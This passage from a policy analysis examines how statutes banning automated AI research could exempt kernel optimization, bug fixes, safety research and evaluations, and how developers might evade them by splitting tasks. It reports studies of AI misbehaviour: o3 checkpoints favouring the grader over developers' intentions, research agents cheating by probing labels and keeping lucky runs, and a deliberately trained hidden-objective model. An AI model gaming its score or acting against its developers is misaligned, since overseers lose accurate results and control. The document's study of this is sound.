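of its old time. For a kernel that takes 10% of the time and becomes twice as fast, that is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the run is 5% shorter. Even an infinitely fast kernel could save only 10%. *AutoKernel* (2026) gives the example of a kernel that takes 60% of the time. Making it 1.5 times as fast makes the whole program 1.25 times as fast. The same improvement to a kernel that takes 5% of the time would save less than 2%.

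Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported an early case of AI doing this work. The agent, which writes and tests many versions of a program, made one of Gemini's main kernels 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of that time. The agent also made a version of Flash Attention up to 32.5% faster, and it cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Because AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, a literal ban on recursive self-improvement might have covered the 1% saving.

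### What agents achieved in 2026

By late 2026, agents could beat expert programmers on many kernels without special preparation. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent a short prompt asking for a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, with instructions not to ask questions or look at the existing code. The agent's kernels beat human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10 operations, with average speedups from 1.14 to 2.34 times. A ban on specialized kernel-writing systems would not have covered this agent, which mostly ran on a model that Anthropic sells for general use.

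The largest search used more than a thousand agents at once. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports that the search produced correct kernels for all 235 problems in a benchmark for Nvidia chips. On the 209 problems that count toward the benchmark's public leaderboards, the kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the reference versions. Adding agents eventually stopped helping because the system couldn't measure kernels reliably enough at the rate the agents produced them.

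Human involvement in kernel optimization varies a lot. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people redirected agents that got stuck but never wrote or edited the kernels. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that can stop after each stage for a programmer's review or run without one. On eight kernels from real models, the system achieved an average speedup of 2.32 times over the reference code, compared with 2.02 times for human-written kernels.

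The effect on a complete model is much smaller than these figures. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents' kernels inside complete models. Kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast by themselves made the models at most 1.25 times as fast, and only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly without changes. Those results date from May, so newer agents may do better, but a kernel's share of the running time still limits the gain. If a kernel takes a tenth of the time in a training run, making it 4.4 times as fast shortens the run by less than 8%.

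Agents can save more chip time by adjusting how a training job uses its chips. Fan and colleagues had an agent change one setting at a time, such as how to divide the model among the chips or which existing kernels to use. On three of Amazon's models, training became 1.7 times as fast on average as with settings chosen by experts, which means 41% less chip time. The largest speedup was 3.9 times. The agent also sped up four of Nvidia's benchmark jobs by 7% to 26%.

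### Other routine work, and who benefits from it

Bug fixing can improve AI research even when nobody touches the training code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, asked a Claude model to write a mathematical description of the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. Customers use such toolkits for many kinds of work, but more reliable agents are also better at AI research.

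Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip, range from general to highly specialized. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind credits its agent of that name with ideas for compilers that cut the storage that software needs by nearly 9%. Other compilers only turn AI models into fast programs. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, asks whether anyone will need them once agents can write the kernels directly. The developers of TVM, one such compiler, answer that agents will still benefit from shared tools. A statute that exempted compilers but not kernels would depend on a division of work between the two that engineers are already reconsidering.

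Data pipelines, the programs that collect and prepare data, also range from ordinary engineering to AI research. AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does, which helps whether the database holds invoices or training documents. But a program that chooses which documents will teach a model the most is doing AI research.

A ban on letting AI agents run long series of experiments would cover ordinary software engineering as well as AI research. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an agent belonging to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had run 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, soon used a variant of the method on code that processes web page templates. The programmer Simon Willison counted 93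 changes from about 120 experiments, including one that cut processing time by about 12%.

| Work | Helps computing in general | Helps mainly large AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixes | Stopping a crash in a library that reads image files | Matching text with the right next word in training code |
| Kernels | Multiplying tables of numbers for a weather forecast | Working out the weight changes for a transformer |
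| Compilers | Making any program smaller | Dividing one model among thousands of chips |
| Data pipelines | Speeding up a database | Choosing documents that teach a model more |
| Searches for better settings | Tuning a web server | Tuning a training method for larger and larger models |

Even the right-hand column contains work that companies far from the frontier need. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times as fast in under four weeks. Scientists use these models to predict and design molecules such as proteins. This work makes AI cheaper to run, so it fits the definition of automated AI research, but few supporters of a ban would want to stop it. Very little engineering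 helps only frontier developers, and most of what does concerns the size of their training runs.

### Proving that open-source libraries don't crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a project that any exemption should protect. Claude wrote mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries and repaired bugs it found, and a separate program checked the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this kind of verification used to take years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They guarantee that, in a simplified model of a computer, each program finishes without a crash or memory error on any input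 under 64 megabytes, but they don't rule out other bugs.

Everyone who uses the libraries benefits, including hospitals and banks. AI companies probably use some of them too, in which case the repairs make AI development slightly more reliable. A prosecutor relying on a broadly worded ban could point out that an AI company's agents did most of the work and that the results help build AI. Anthropic might also train its next model on the successful proofs, since computer-checked examples make good training data. That training would be a separate act, and a statute could regulate it without forbidding the proofs.

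### Exempting a list of activities

Suppose a statute bans automated AI research in general. A drafter could then write:

> This prohibition does not apply to fixing bugs, optimizing kernels, or maintaining compilers and data pipelines.

Engineers would understand this sentence, and a company could train its staff to follow it. But it would wrongly exempt any work that a company can describe as one of the listed activities. A company could call a new way of choosing training documents pipeline maintenance, or call a better optimizer a repair to the old one. The sentence would also prohibit useful work that the drafter forgot, including the library proofs, because proving that code is correct is neither fixing a bug nor maintaining a compiler. Hyperparameter searches are missing from the list too, so a hospital's agent could not tune a small model that reads scans, but adding them would let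 a frontier company run 700 training experiments every two days.

The Amazon system is one possible model for tightening the list. Before each job, it sorts every changed setting into one of three groups. It allows changes that affect only how the chips carry out the same calculation, and refuses those known to alter what the model learns, such as a different optimizer or different data. It lets other changes run but records them for review, and rejects the result if the model's error at the first training step differs from the original by more than 5%. A statute could similarly exempt a faster kernel only if it gives the same results as the old one.

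The statute would have to specify how much the results may differ. Wang and colleagues accepted differences of about 1% in most of their tests and up to 10% in a few. Those limits suit kernel research but would be loose for a law, because a company could switch to less precise arithmetic, a well-known way to make training cheaper, and still pass. Fan and colleagues designed their checks never to reject a legitimate speedup, accepting that subtle faults will sometimes get through. A regulator would probably rather reject some legitimate speedups than approve a change that should have failed.

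A bug fix can't pass a same-results test, because its purpose is to change the results. The exemption would need to compare the repaired code with a description of its intended behavior, written before anyone found the bug. Without that earlier description, a company could call any improvement a repair. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and that writing the right specification is now the slow part. The legal test would likewise show only that the code matches its description, and writing the right description would be the slow part.

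### Exempting most developers

> This prohibition does not apply to anyone who has never trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, that uses the same number to select advanced AI systems for federal testing. Used as an exemption, that number would let students, hospitals and Shopify carry on as before. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has no such exemption and applies to every "person or entity".

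The sentence wrongly exempts the frontier companies' suppliers. Dumoulin has published the kernels from the thousand-agent search, and any company can download them. Barber mentions a startup, Flapping Airplanes, that raised a billion dollars partly by demonstrating software for building very large kernels. A frontier developer could buy from such firms what its own agents were not allowed to make, unless the ban also covered work done on its behalf.

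It also wrongly covers nearly everything a large company does outside its main models. Theorem could let agents prove facts about open-source libraries, but Anthropic couldn't be sure its own agents were allowed to. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. This wording would prohibit Google from doing that work, though a university still could.

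### Exempting small gains

> This prohibition does not apply to a change that reduces the cost of a training run by less than 10%.

This wording protects the library proofs, which don't make training cheaper, and the kernel that saves 5%. But fourteen changes that each save 5% would together more than halve the cost of training, because 0.95^14 is about 0.49. Karpathy's 20 improvements would all have been lawful too, since they saved about 10% in total. A limit on total savings over a year would help, though it would give companies a reason to split or relabel their work.

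A rule that bans large speedups would wrongly catch those that come from fixing poor engineering. One public training recipe that Fan and colleagues adapted used 3.2% of the chips' theoretical speed. Their agent made it 2.6 times as fast, which still used only 8.5%. A badly run laboratory would break the law by catching up with its competitors, even though a well-run one could legally stay ahead through small steps. Klarna would also break the law by doubling the speed of a model unrelated to frontier AI.

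The drafter also has to specify what the 10% measures. The kernels in the test by Oliaro and colleagues would far exceed the limit if measured separately, but many would fall below it if measured as part of a complete model. Chip-hours for the whole run would be the fairest unit, since counting FLOP misses most kernel improvements.

### Exempting work outside frontier training runs

> This prohibition applies to automated engineering only if someone uses the result in a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

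This wording would exempt Klarna's model and the biology models, whoever did the work. It would also exempt Google's DNA model, which makes it better than an exemption based on the type of developer. However, it would wrongly allow a frontier company to develop methods on small models and stockpile those methods. It would also allow improvements to inference, which make research agents cheaper to run.

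Taken literally, the rule wrongly applies to the programmer of a shared library, who can't know which companies will use it. If one of Claude's repairs ended up in a frontier developer's training software, Anthropic and Theorem could become liable for another company's decision. The duty should therefore fall on the company that starts the training run, because it controls which software goes into the run and can record each change that agents have made to that software.

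This approach seems the best starting point of the four, but it needs to include a version of the activity list. Otherwise an agent couldn't repair a crash in a large training run. The rule could let a company use an agent's change in such a run if the change gives the same results as the old code or corrects a bug against an earlier specification. Updates to shared software could qualify without a test if the company took the same version as everyone else. New optimizers and ways of choosing data would need approval, however small the gain.

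This lets agents make frontier training cheaper, which may worry a drafter who fears rapid progress, but the chip limits how far they can go. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the agent got one 70-billion-parameter model running at 46% of the chips' theoretical speed, up from 36%. Perfect engineering could speed that job up further by at most a factor of 2.2. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) reports agents getting close to a similar limit. Over 12 days, they made three kernels for a small Google model about nine times as fast on an unfamiliar chip. Each finished kernel took no more than 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights. Better chips raise the limit, but nobody has found a comparable limit for training methods.

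A faster kernel can also make an expensive method affordable. Suppose a company knows that its model would learn better from very long documents but can't pay for the extra computation. An agent then writes a kernel that processes long documents at a fifth of the cost and gives exactly the same results as the old one. The kernel would be lawful under the combined rule, but the company would need approval to train on the longer documents because that would change the data.

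## Keeping safety research and evaluation lawful

A rule that requires approval for every new training method would also delay safety research, because many safety methods are training methods. Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment), understand what happens inside them (interpretability) and measure what they can do (evaluation). This work needs capable models, and some of it makes models more capable. Most supporters of a ban want safety research to continue, so a drafter has to describe it in terms that don't also cover the prohibited research.

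### How a safety method became a product

The best-known example is learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, wanted to train AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a program to predict the answers, then trained the robot to move in ways the program predicted people would prefer. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give.

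OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the feedback stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

A cap on computing power would hardly have affected this work. A test based on benchmark scores might also have missed it, since the feedback training slightly lowered the model's scores on several standard benchmarks. A purpose clause would have protected the 2017 experiments, and probably the 2022 ones, because OpenAI sincerely described both as alignment research.

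People still disagree about whether the work was a mistake. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 study, argued in 2023 that companies could have made useful chatbots in other ways that worked nearly as well, so the method had sped up AI only a little. Critics think the method made AI profitable and so attracted the money that now pays for larger models. A regulator in 2017 would have had to predict these effects from a demonstration of a robot doing backflips.

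### Knowledge of how training changes a model

Much recent safety research studies reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how a habit can spread during this training even though nobody rewards it. The paper uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

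where the covariance, Cov, measures how much the trait and the reward rise together.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.6, the others earn 0.5, and training scales the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. The average reward is 0.52, so after one round the share of flattering answers is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.52, or about 23%. Flattery spread because the flattering answers also happened to be better, although the grader never rewarded flattery itself. In the paper's simplest experiment, a trait became more common when the researchers linked it to good answers and less common when they linked it to bad ones. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread.

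A developer could use this to detect when deception is about to spread, and then change the training to prevent it. They could also make the model stronger by choosing problems that spread useful habits, such as checking a calculation.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) shows how research into understanding training can also speed it up. In tests on eight language models, the most important changes to the weights followed almost a straight line during training, so a program can extrapolate the rest of a run from its early part. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A safety team studying the same question could easily have found the same shortcut.

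Safety research that warns about a training method sometimes helps developers use that method. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a simplified mathematical model, predicts that more varied training makes an AI model more likely to think about how to get reward. Varied training is an obvious way to build an agent that does many jobs well, so a company could use such a result to decide how much variety it can safely add.

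Other studies require capable models but don't produce them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. Apollo Research, which did the study with OpenAI, concludes that this training can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they expect a higher reward. A ban on making or possessing such models would also prevent researchers from studying the ones they most need to study.

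An inspector can't separate the two kinds of work by technique either. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behavior, including in areas the training didn't cover. This training differs from ordinary capability training in what the scenarios reward, so an inspector would have to read the scenarios as well as the code.

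### Agents that do alignment research

The hardest case for a ban on automated AI research is safety research that agents do themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the Anthropic project in which agents scored 97% and people 23%. Those figures measure how much of a gap the researchers closed. A small, weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and some of its labels are wrong. The score is

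(result − weak model) / (best possible result − weak model),

where the best possible result comes from training the strong model on correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the best possible result were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

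In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on separate computers for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their best methods, which scored 0.93, used an interpretability technique to search the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

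The score overstates the practical benefit. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. The researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some learned the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, and others kept whichever lucky run scored best.

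The case for an exemption is that safety research has more promising ideas than people to test them, and AI agents could test them cheaply. Banning agents from this work would also prolong any pause that depends on safety progress. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their proposed halt once alignment research has a record of solving problems over several years. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing AI down but disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and campaign almost full time.

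The case against is that this research needs the same agents as the forbidden work. A company could turn the Anthropic project into capability research by scoring the agents on how little compute a small language model needed to learn to predict text. The same nine agents, using the same forum, would then look for more efficient training methods. Even the original problem is close to capability research, because a company that runs out of reliable human labels would like to train strong models with labels from weak ones. Wen and colleagues add that the logs of failed experiments would make good training data for future research agents.

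Scher and colleagues also doubt that the plan would work. Early research agents might be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems. More capable agents would be more dangerous if their own goals were wrong, and they would then be a poor choice to check the alignment of their successors. These doubts are a good reason not to rely entirely on automated safety research, but a weaker reason to ban it, since a government could allow the research without relaxing any other limit.

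A drafter can exempt some projects from a ban on using agents for AI research and leave the rest unlawful. An exemption is harder to limit if the ban covers the agents themselves, because any useful exemption has to let somebody keep them, and whoever keeps them can also use them for other work.

### What evaluators do

Evaluators build tasks that the best models can't yet finish, then try to get a model's best performance on them. They write better instructions, supply software tools and allow several attempts. Sometimes they also train the model briefly on examples, because a model that refuses a task or does it poorly may succeed afterward. Scher expects tests of AI research ability to include such training, and notes that nobody can yet prove an upper limit on what a model can do, which means evaluators always have a reason to try for better performance.

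To learn whether an agent can do AI research, an evaluator has to ask it to do some, such as making a small training run cheaper. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator has carried out automated AI research and may have discovered a new method, so under a ban with no exemption for evaluations, the test would be lawful only if the agent failed.

Some evaluators deliberately build models that misbehave. In one Anthropic exercise, a team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify that objective. S. 5493 lists the capacity to deceive humans among its precursor characteristics, so a deceptive model could be illegal even if evaluators built it for practice.

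The bill provides for some safety work, since its new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But removing a capability takes research. Somebody has to work out how to remove it and then test the removal by trying hard to bring the capability back, and AI agents would be good at both.

Evaluation can also help capability research directly. Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need a set of problems and a way to score answers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has models repair 2,294 real faults in open-source software and scores the repairs with automatic tests. It also provides a separate set of about 19,000 similar problems for training. A company that never trains on the test itself can still make thousands of problems like it and train on those until its model's score goes up.

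The Anthropic project mixed evaluation with development on a smaller scale. The agents could submit any number of answers to the final test, so the test became part of their search. The researchers then published the whole environment, including the data and baselines. Other scientists can now repeat the work, and a company could use the same environment to train research agents.

Evaluators can keep their tasks secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound. A statute could protect writing and running tests, and treat training a model on them as a separate act. That would cover most evaluation work, though it would need an exception for the brief training evaluators use to find out what a model can do.

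### Four ways to write the exemption

A drafter can base an exemption for safety research on its stated purpose, who does it, prior approval, or limits on how the results are used. The table applies each exemption to the nine-agent project, a safety team that accidentally finds a way to make training 2.5 times as fast, and a small independent evaluator.

| Exemption | Nine-agent alignment project | Accidental 2.5-fold speedup | Small independent evaluator |
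| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | Lawful | Lawful if the team was studying safety | Lawful |
| Licensed institution | Lawful if Anthropic has a license | Depends on where it happens | Unlawful without a license |
| Prior approval | Lawful after a review | Lawful if the approved plan covered the experiment | Lawful after a review |
| Limits on use | Lawful, but not the trial on a commercial model | Lawful to find, unlawful to use in a frontier run | Lawful |

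A test based on the research's stated purpose is the most permissive and the easiest to abuse. The export rule on security flaws checks who receives the findings. A similar check would help little here, because the company that needs a safety finding may also want to train a stronger model.

Licensing suits evaluation better than research in general, because a government needs only a few institutions to test the most advanced models. S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI risk evaluation, gives this job to the Department of Energy. Congress Docket's summary lists classified testing, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards and, where feasible, independent assessments by third parties. Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine training runs as well as finished models, which would show the assessors much more of the methods a ban is meant to restrict.

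A license for a whole institution would cover too much at a company like Anthropic, which employs both safety researchers and the people who train the next Claude. Limiting licenses to independent bodies would avoid that problem but exclude many of the researchers with the best access to models. It would also exclude graduate students, unless the law exempted work on small models.

Khanna's planned bill would require prior approval. For safety research, the main drawback is delay. A 30-day review would take six times as long as the nine-agent project. Scher thinks software could do much of the screening, which would shorten the delay, but a reviewer also needs something definite to examine. A list of planned experiments wouldn't work, because the agents chose their experiments as they went. They did worse when the researchers gave them a fixed procedure or a list of specific ideas.

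A regulator could instead approve the score that the agents will try to maximize. It would learn more from an application that states this score, the models and the number of chips than from a paragraph about the team's motives. If the agents were later given a different score to maximize, the change would appear in the logs. The applicant would also have to rule out the kinds of cheating that Wen and colleagues saw, since an agent that exploits a loophole is no longer working on the approved problem.

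Limits on use avoid questions about motive and require no license. They also let a safety team keep working after an awkward discovery. But like any rule that acts only on results, they don't prevent the knowledge from being created, and it can then leak.

### Carve-outs in MIRI's draft treaty

Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Its last paragraph lets the treaty body authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. Each carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, a group of member governments. A carve-out can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

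The November 2025 version drops the vote. The treaty's technical body grants carve-outs itself, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. This lets the United States or China block a safety evaluation that most other governments want, which no single government could do under the two-thirds rule. The two countries are more likely to sign a treaty that gives them a veto, but the veto makes safety research depend on relations between them.

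Most evaluators wouldn't need a carve-out. Running a finished model isn't training, and brief training to draw out a model's abilities would usually stay below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which reporting begins. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips take about a week to reach that level. The carve-out matters for larger studies, such as repeating a long reinforcement learning run to see when a model starts seeking reward. Such a study leaves behind a trained model, which Article IV doesn't require anyone to destroy, so a drafter should make destroying it a condition of the carve-out.

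Article IV also covers only training. The nine-agent project used small models and training runs of less than two hours, so the compute limits would not have affected it, but the research restrictions in Article VIII might have. The November version's protection for research on particular applications doesn't mention alignment. A safety researcher could argue that their work doesn't materially advance toward superintelligence, but the treaty body could disagree and monitor or ban it. This leaves a surprising amount to an official's discretion in a treaty that may end only when alignment research succeeds.

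### Whether companies would relabel their work

The obvious objection to any of these exemptions is that developers would label capability research as safety research. A more reliable agent is safer and sells better, so a team that improves reliability can honestly give either reason for its work. The incentive to choose the safety label would also be much stronger than it is today, because the label would decide whether the work was legal. Companies could offer three main assurances in reply.

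One option is to separate safety staff from the team building the next model, giving them their own chips, agents and managers, and no access to the next model's code. This would make it harder to share methods informally and would give inspectors a boundary to watch. But the o3 study needed saved versions from a real training run, and a safety team without such access would end up studying models that nobody uses. Separation also keeps the people who find a problem apart from those who could fix it. A workable arrangement would probably let models go to the safety team freely and require a record of everything that comes back.

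Disclosure is easier to require. A company could give a regulator its registered plans, its agents' logs and its results, and software could compare them. Over a few years, these comparisons would show whether one team's safety findings were repeatedly used to make training cheaper. Public disclosure would be riskier because it would reveal any useful method to everyone. Scher suggests that authorities review sensitive papers before publication. Scher and colleagues would also place auditors inside projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", a description that fits much of the alignment research in this section.

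Disclosure works only if honest teams can report without fear of punishment. Under Article IX of the November draft, each government would set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries of restricted methods. A statute could also protect a team from prosecution if it reports its discovery within a few days and stops developing the method. The team that found the 2.5-fold speedup would then have good reason to tell the regulator before telling colleagues.

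The strongest assurance is a ban on using the results in frontier training. If a company can't use a method in its next large model, it gains little by disguising the research. Inspectors could enforce the ban by reading the training code, as they would under MIRI's approved list of techniques. Like that list, the ban would be weak against secret data centers.

Applied strictly, though, the bar would also keep safety methods out of the models that most need them. OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits to make its models behave better, which it couldn't do if the method were banned from training. The bar therefore needs an exception for methods that a regulator has approved. Applicants could test small models against a well-tuned baseline to show how much the method improves behavior and how much it improves capabilities in general. The regulator would then have to decide how much extra capability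 to accept for a given gain in safety. Training on human feedback would have been difficult to assess, because it made models both safer and more useful by teaching them to give the answers people wanted.

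## Preventing evasion through split tasks and general-purpose agents

A developer that wanted to avoid an approval requirement could relabel its research as safety work, or have an employee approve plans without reading them. It could also use task decomposition, which doesn't require anyone to lie, and divide the research into pieces that each look too ordinary to need approval.

Suppose a company wants a better way to choose documents for training an AI model. Its staff ask agents for a program that scores every document in a folder, a program that sorts a table, a script that runs the same job on two sets of files, and a chart comparing two columns of numbers. Programmers make requests like these every day, and a bank might make all four. Only someone who had all the requests and knew what the documents were for could tell that the requests were parts of an AI research project.

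Honest teams also divide their work, because small pieces are easier to test and undo. Agents often do the same, with one agent splitting an assignment and passing the parts to others. A statute therefore has to specify when separate pieces count as one project, rather than treat division itself as wrongdoing.

### Twenty small gains

Suppose a statute ignores any change that improves training efficiency by less than 5%, and agents find twenty improvements of 3% each. Every change is lawful. If the gains are independent, together they make training

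1.03^20 ≈ 1.81

times as efficient, so the same model needs about 45% less computation. A team that found one such improvement every week would reach 1.03^52, or about 4.65, within a year.

In practice, gains often overlap because two changes may fix the same inefficiency. A regulator should therefore compare the training method with all the changes to the method with none, instead of multiplying the gains that a company reports. This comparison also makes measurement error less of a problem. If an error shifts an estimated gain by 11%, a regulator cannot tell whether a single change gained 3% or 6%. With the same error, the combined gain would still be a factor of about 1.6 to 2.0, far above 5%.

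### The crime of splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split a transaction into smaller ones to avoid these reports, a practice known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the rules, including people who attempt structuring or help others do it. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

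The regulations define structuring very broadly in every respect except purpose. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual from American bank regulators, the definition covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days". It also covers people who act together or on someone else's behalf, so using several banks or friends makes no difference. But FFIEC warns banks not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring.

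The bank's own duty is much simpler. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, from the Treasury's financial crime office (FinCEN), explains that a bank doesn't have to add up deposits from different business days when deciding whether to report a large cash transaction. A customer who spreads deposits over several days to avoid the report still commits the offense of structuring. According to *4.26.13.1 Overview*, from an older IRS manual, the definition of structuring was not meant to expand what banks must report.

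AI law could copy this approach. Developers would add up their gains using a fixed formula, and deliberately arranging work to escape the formula would be a separate offense. The offense alone would not be enough, because it would cover only deliberate evasion. If a manager asks for cheaper training and the agents divide the job into small changes as they always do, nobody intends to evade anything, even if the changes nearly double training efficiency.

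### Tax law, attempt and conspiracy

Under the step-transaction doctrine, tax courts can treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. The strictest version, from the Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), requires "a binding commitment to take the later steps". Under a looser version, courts ask whether the parties intended from the outset to reach the final result. Courts also ask whether the steps are so interdependent that one "would have been fruitless without a completion of the series".

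The dependence test is attractive for AI because it relies less on anyone's state of mind. A program that sorts documents by score is useless without the scores, so the two requests would count as one. But the test would miss the twenty gains of 3%, since each is worth having on its own. The test of intended results would catch them too easily, because every AI company intends from the outset to build a better model. These doctrines are also mostly used to decide how much tax somebody owes. A regulator could use them to judge whether an application describes a whole project, but they are too loose to define a crime.

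Attempt and conspiracy charges let prosecutors act before a project is finished. The Model Penal Code defines attempt to include a "substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate" in a crime. The main federal conspiracy statute applies when "two or more persons conspire" to commit an offense and one of them does "any act to effect the object of the conspiracy". That act can itself be legal, such as renting chips, so conspiracy charges suit projects split into separate tasks. Two managers who agree to break the ban can be guilty of conspiracy, but a manager who works only with AI agents can't be, because an AI agent isn't a person in law.

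Federal law also punishes a person who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person did it directly. This covers a manager who divides forbidden research among unsuspecting contractors, and it should cover one who divides it among AI agents. Like attempt and conspiracy, this liability depends on someone's intent.

### An aggregation clause

A rule that requires approval for every new training method, however small the gain, has less need to add gains together. It would produce a great many applications, though, so a drafter may prefer to ignore small changes and add them up later:

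> A developer must obtain approval before a training run of more than 10^26 operations if AI agents' changes to the developer's training methods in the previous 12 months together improve training efficiency by more than 50%. Changes made by agents working for an affiliate or contractor, in any country, also count.

Under this clause, the fourteenth gain of 3% would trigger the duty, because fourteen such gains compound to about 51% (1.03^14 ≈ 1.51). Nobody would have to prove a purpose. The developer would need to keep four kinds of records.

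| What the developer must know | Record required | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its methods 12 months earlier | A working copy of the old code, data choices and settings | Old code may not run on new chips |
| Which changes agents made | The origin of each change | People and agents edit the same files |
| The combined gain | Tests at several model sizes, with and without the changes | The gain may vary with size |
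| What outsiders contributed | Matching records from affiliates and contractors | Suppliers may refuse or keep no records |

The hardest part would be determining whether a person or an agent originated each change. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a clause that counted every change containing agent-written code would count nearly all of the company's changes. It would therefore limit total progress in training methods, much as MIRI's draft does. A clause that counted only agents' ideas would cover far less, but inspectors would have to reconstruct whether a person or an agent had each idea. A reasonable compromise is to presume that an agent made the change unless the developer can show that a person chose the question and judged the result.

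Because the clause counts gains over only 12 months, a company that stayed just below the limit could make training about 3.4 times as efficient in three years (1.5^3) without approval. That may be acceptable to a drafter who only wants to slow progress, but one who wants agents to stop altogether would need a fixed baseline, so that old gains never dropped out of the total. Every large run would then eventually need approval.

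### Who should carry the duty

A general-purpose agent does many kinds of computer work and was not built specifically for AI research. A ban on systems built for AI research would therefore miss agents like the kernel-writing one in the *JustGoal* experiment, while a ban on every system capable of AI research would also cover the hospital's agent. The duty has to fall on the user who assigns the work, the provider of the agent or the owner of the chips.

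The user is the natural choice to bear the legal duty, because only the user knows what all the split tasks are for. A duty on users also leaves a hospital free to use a general-purpose agent for clinical trials. But the user has the most to gain from hiding a prohibited project, and a regulator can't inspect millions of users. The duty would work best for a few large developers that already have to keep records.

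There are fewer AI providers than users, and providers can refuse or report suspicious requests. But a customer can split a project among several providers, and none of them would see the whole project unless they shared customer data. Close monitoring would also expose confidential work by hospitals and law firms. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately has no provider to refuse or report their requests.

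Large data centers have few owners, and those owners can count chips and hours of use without understanding the code, so they are well placed to report large training runs. They would miss many small experiments, including those that need only a handful of chips.

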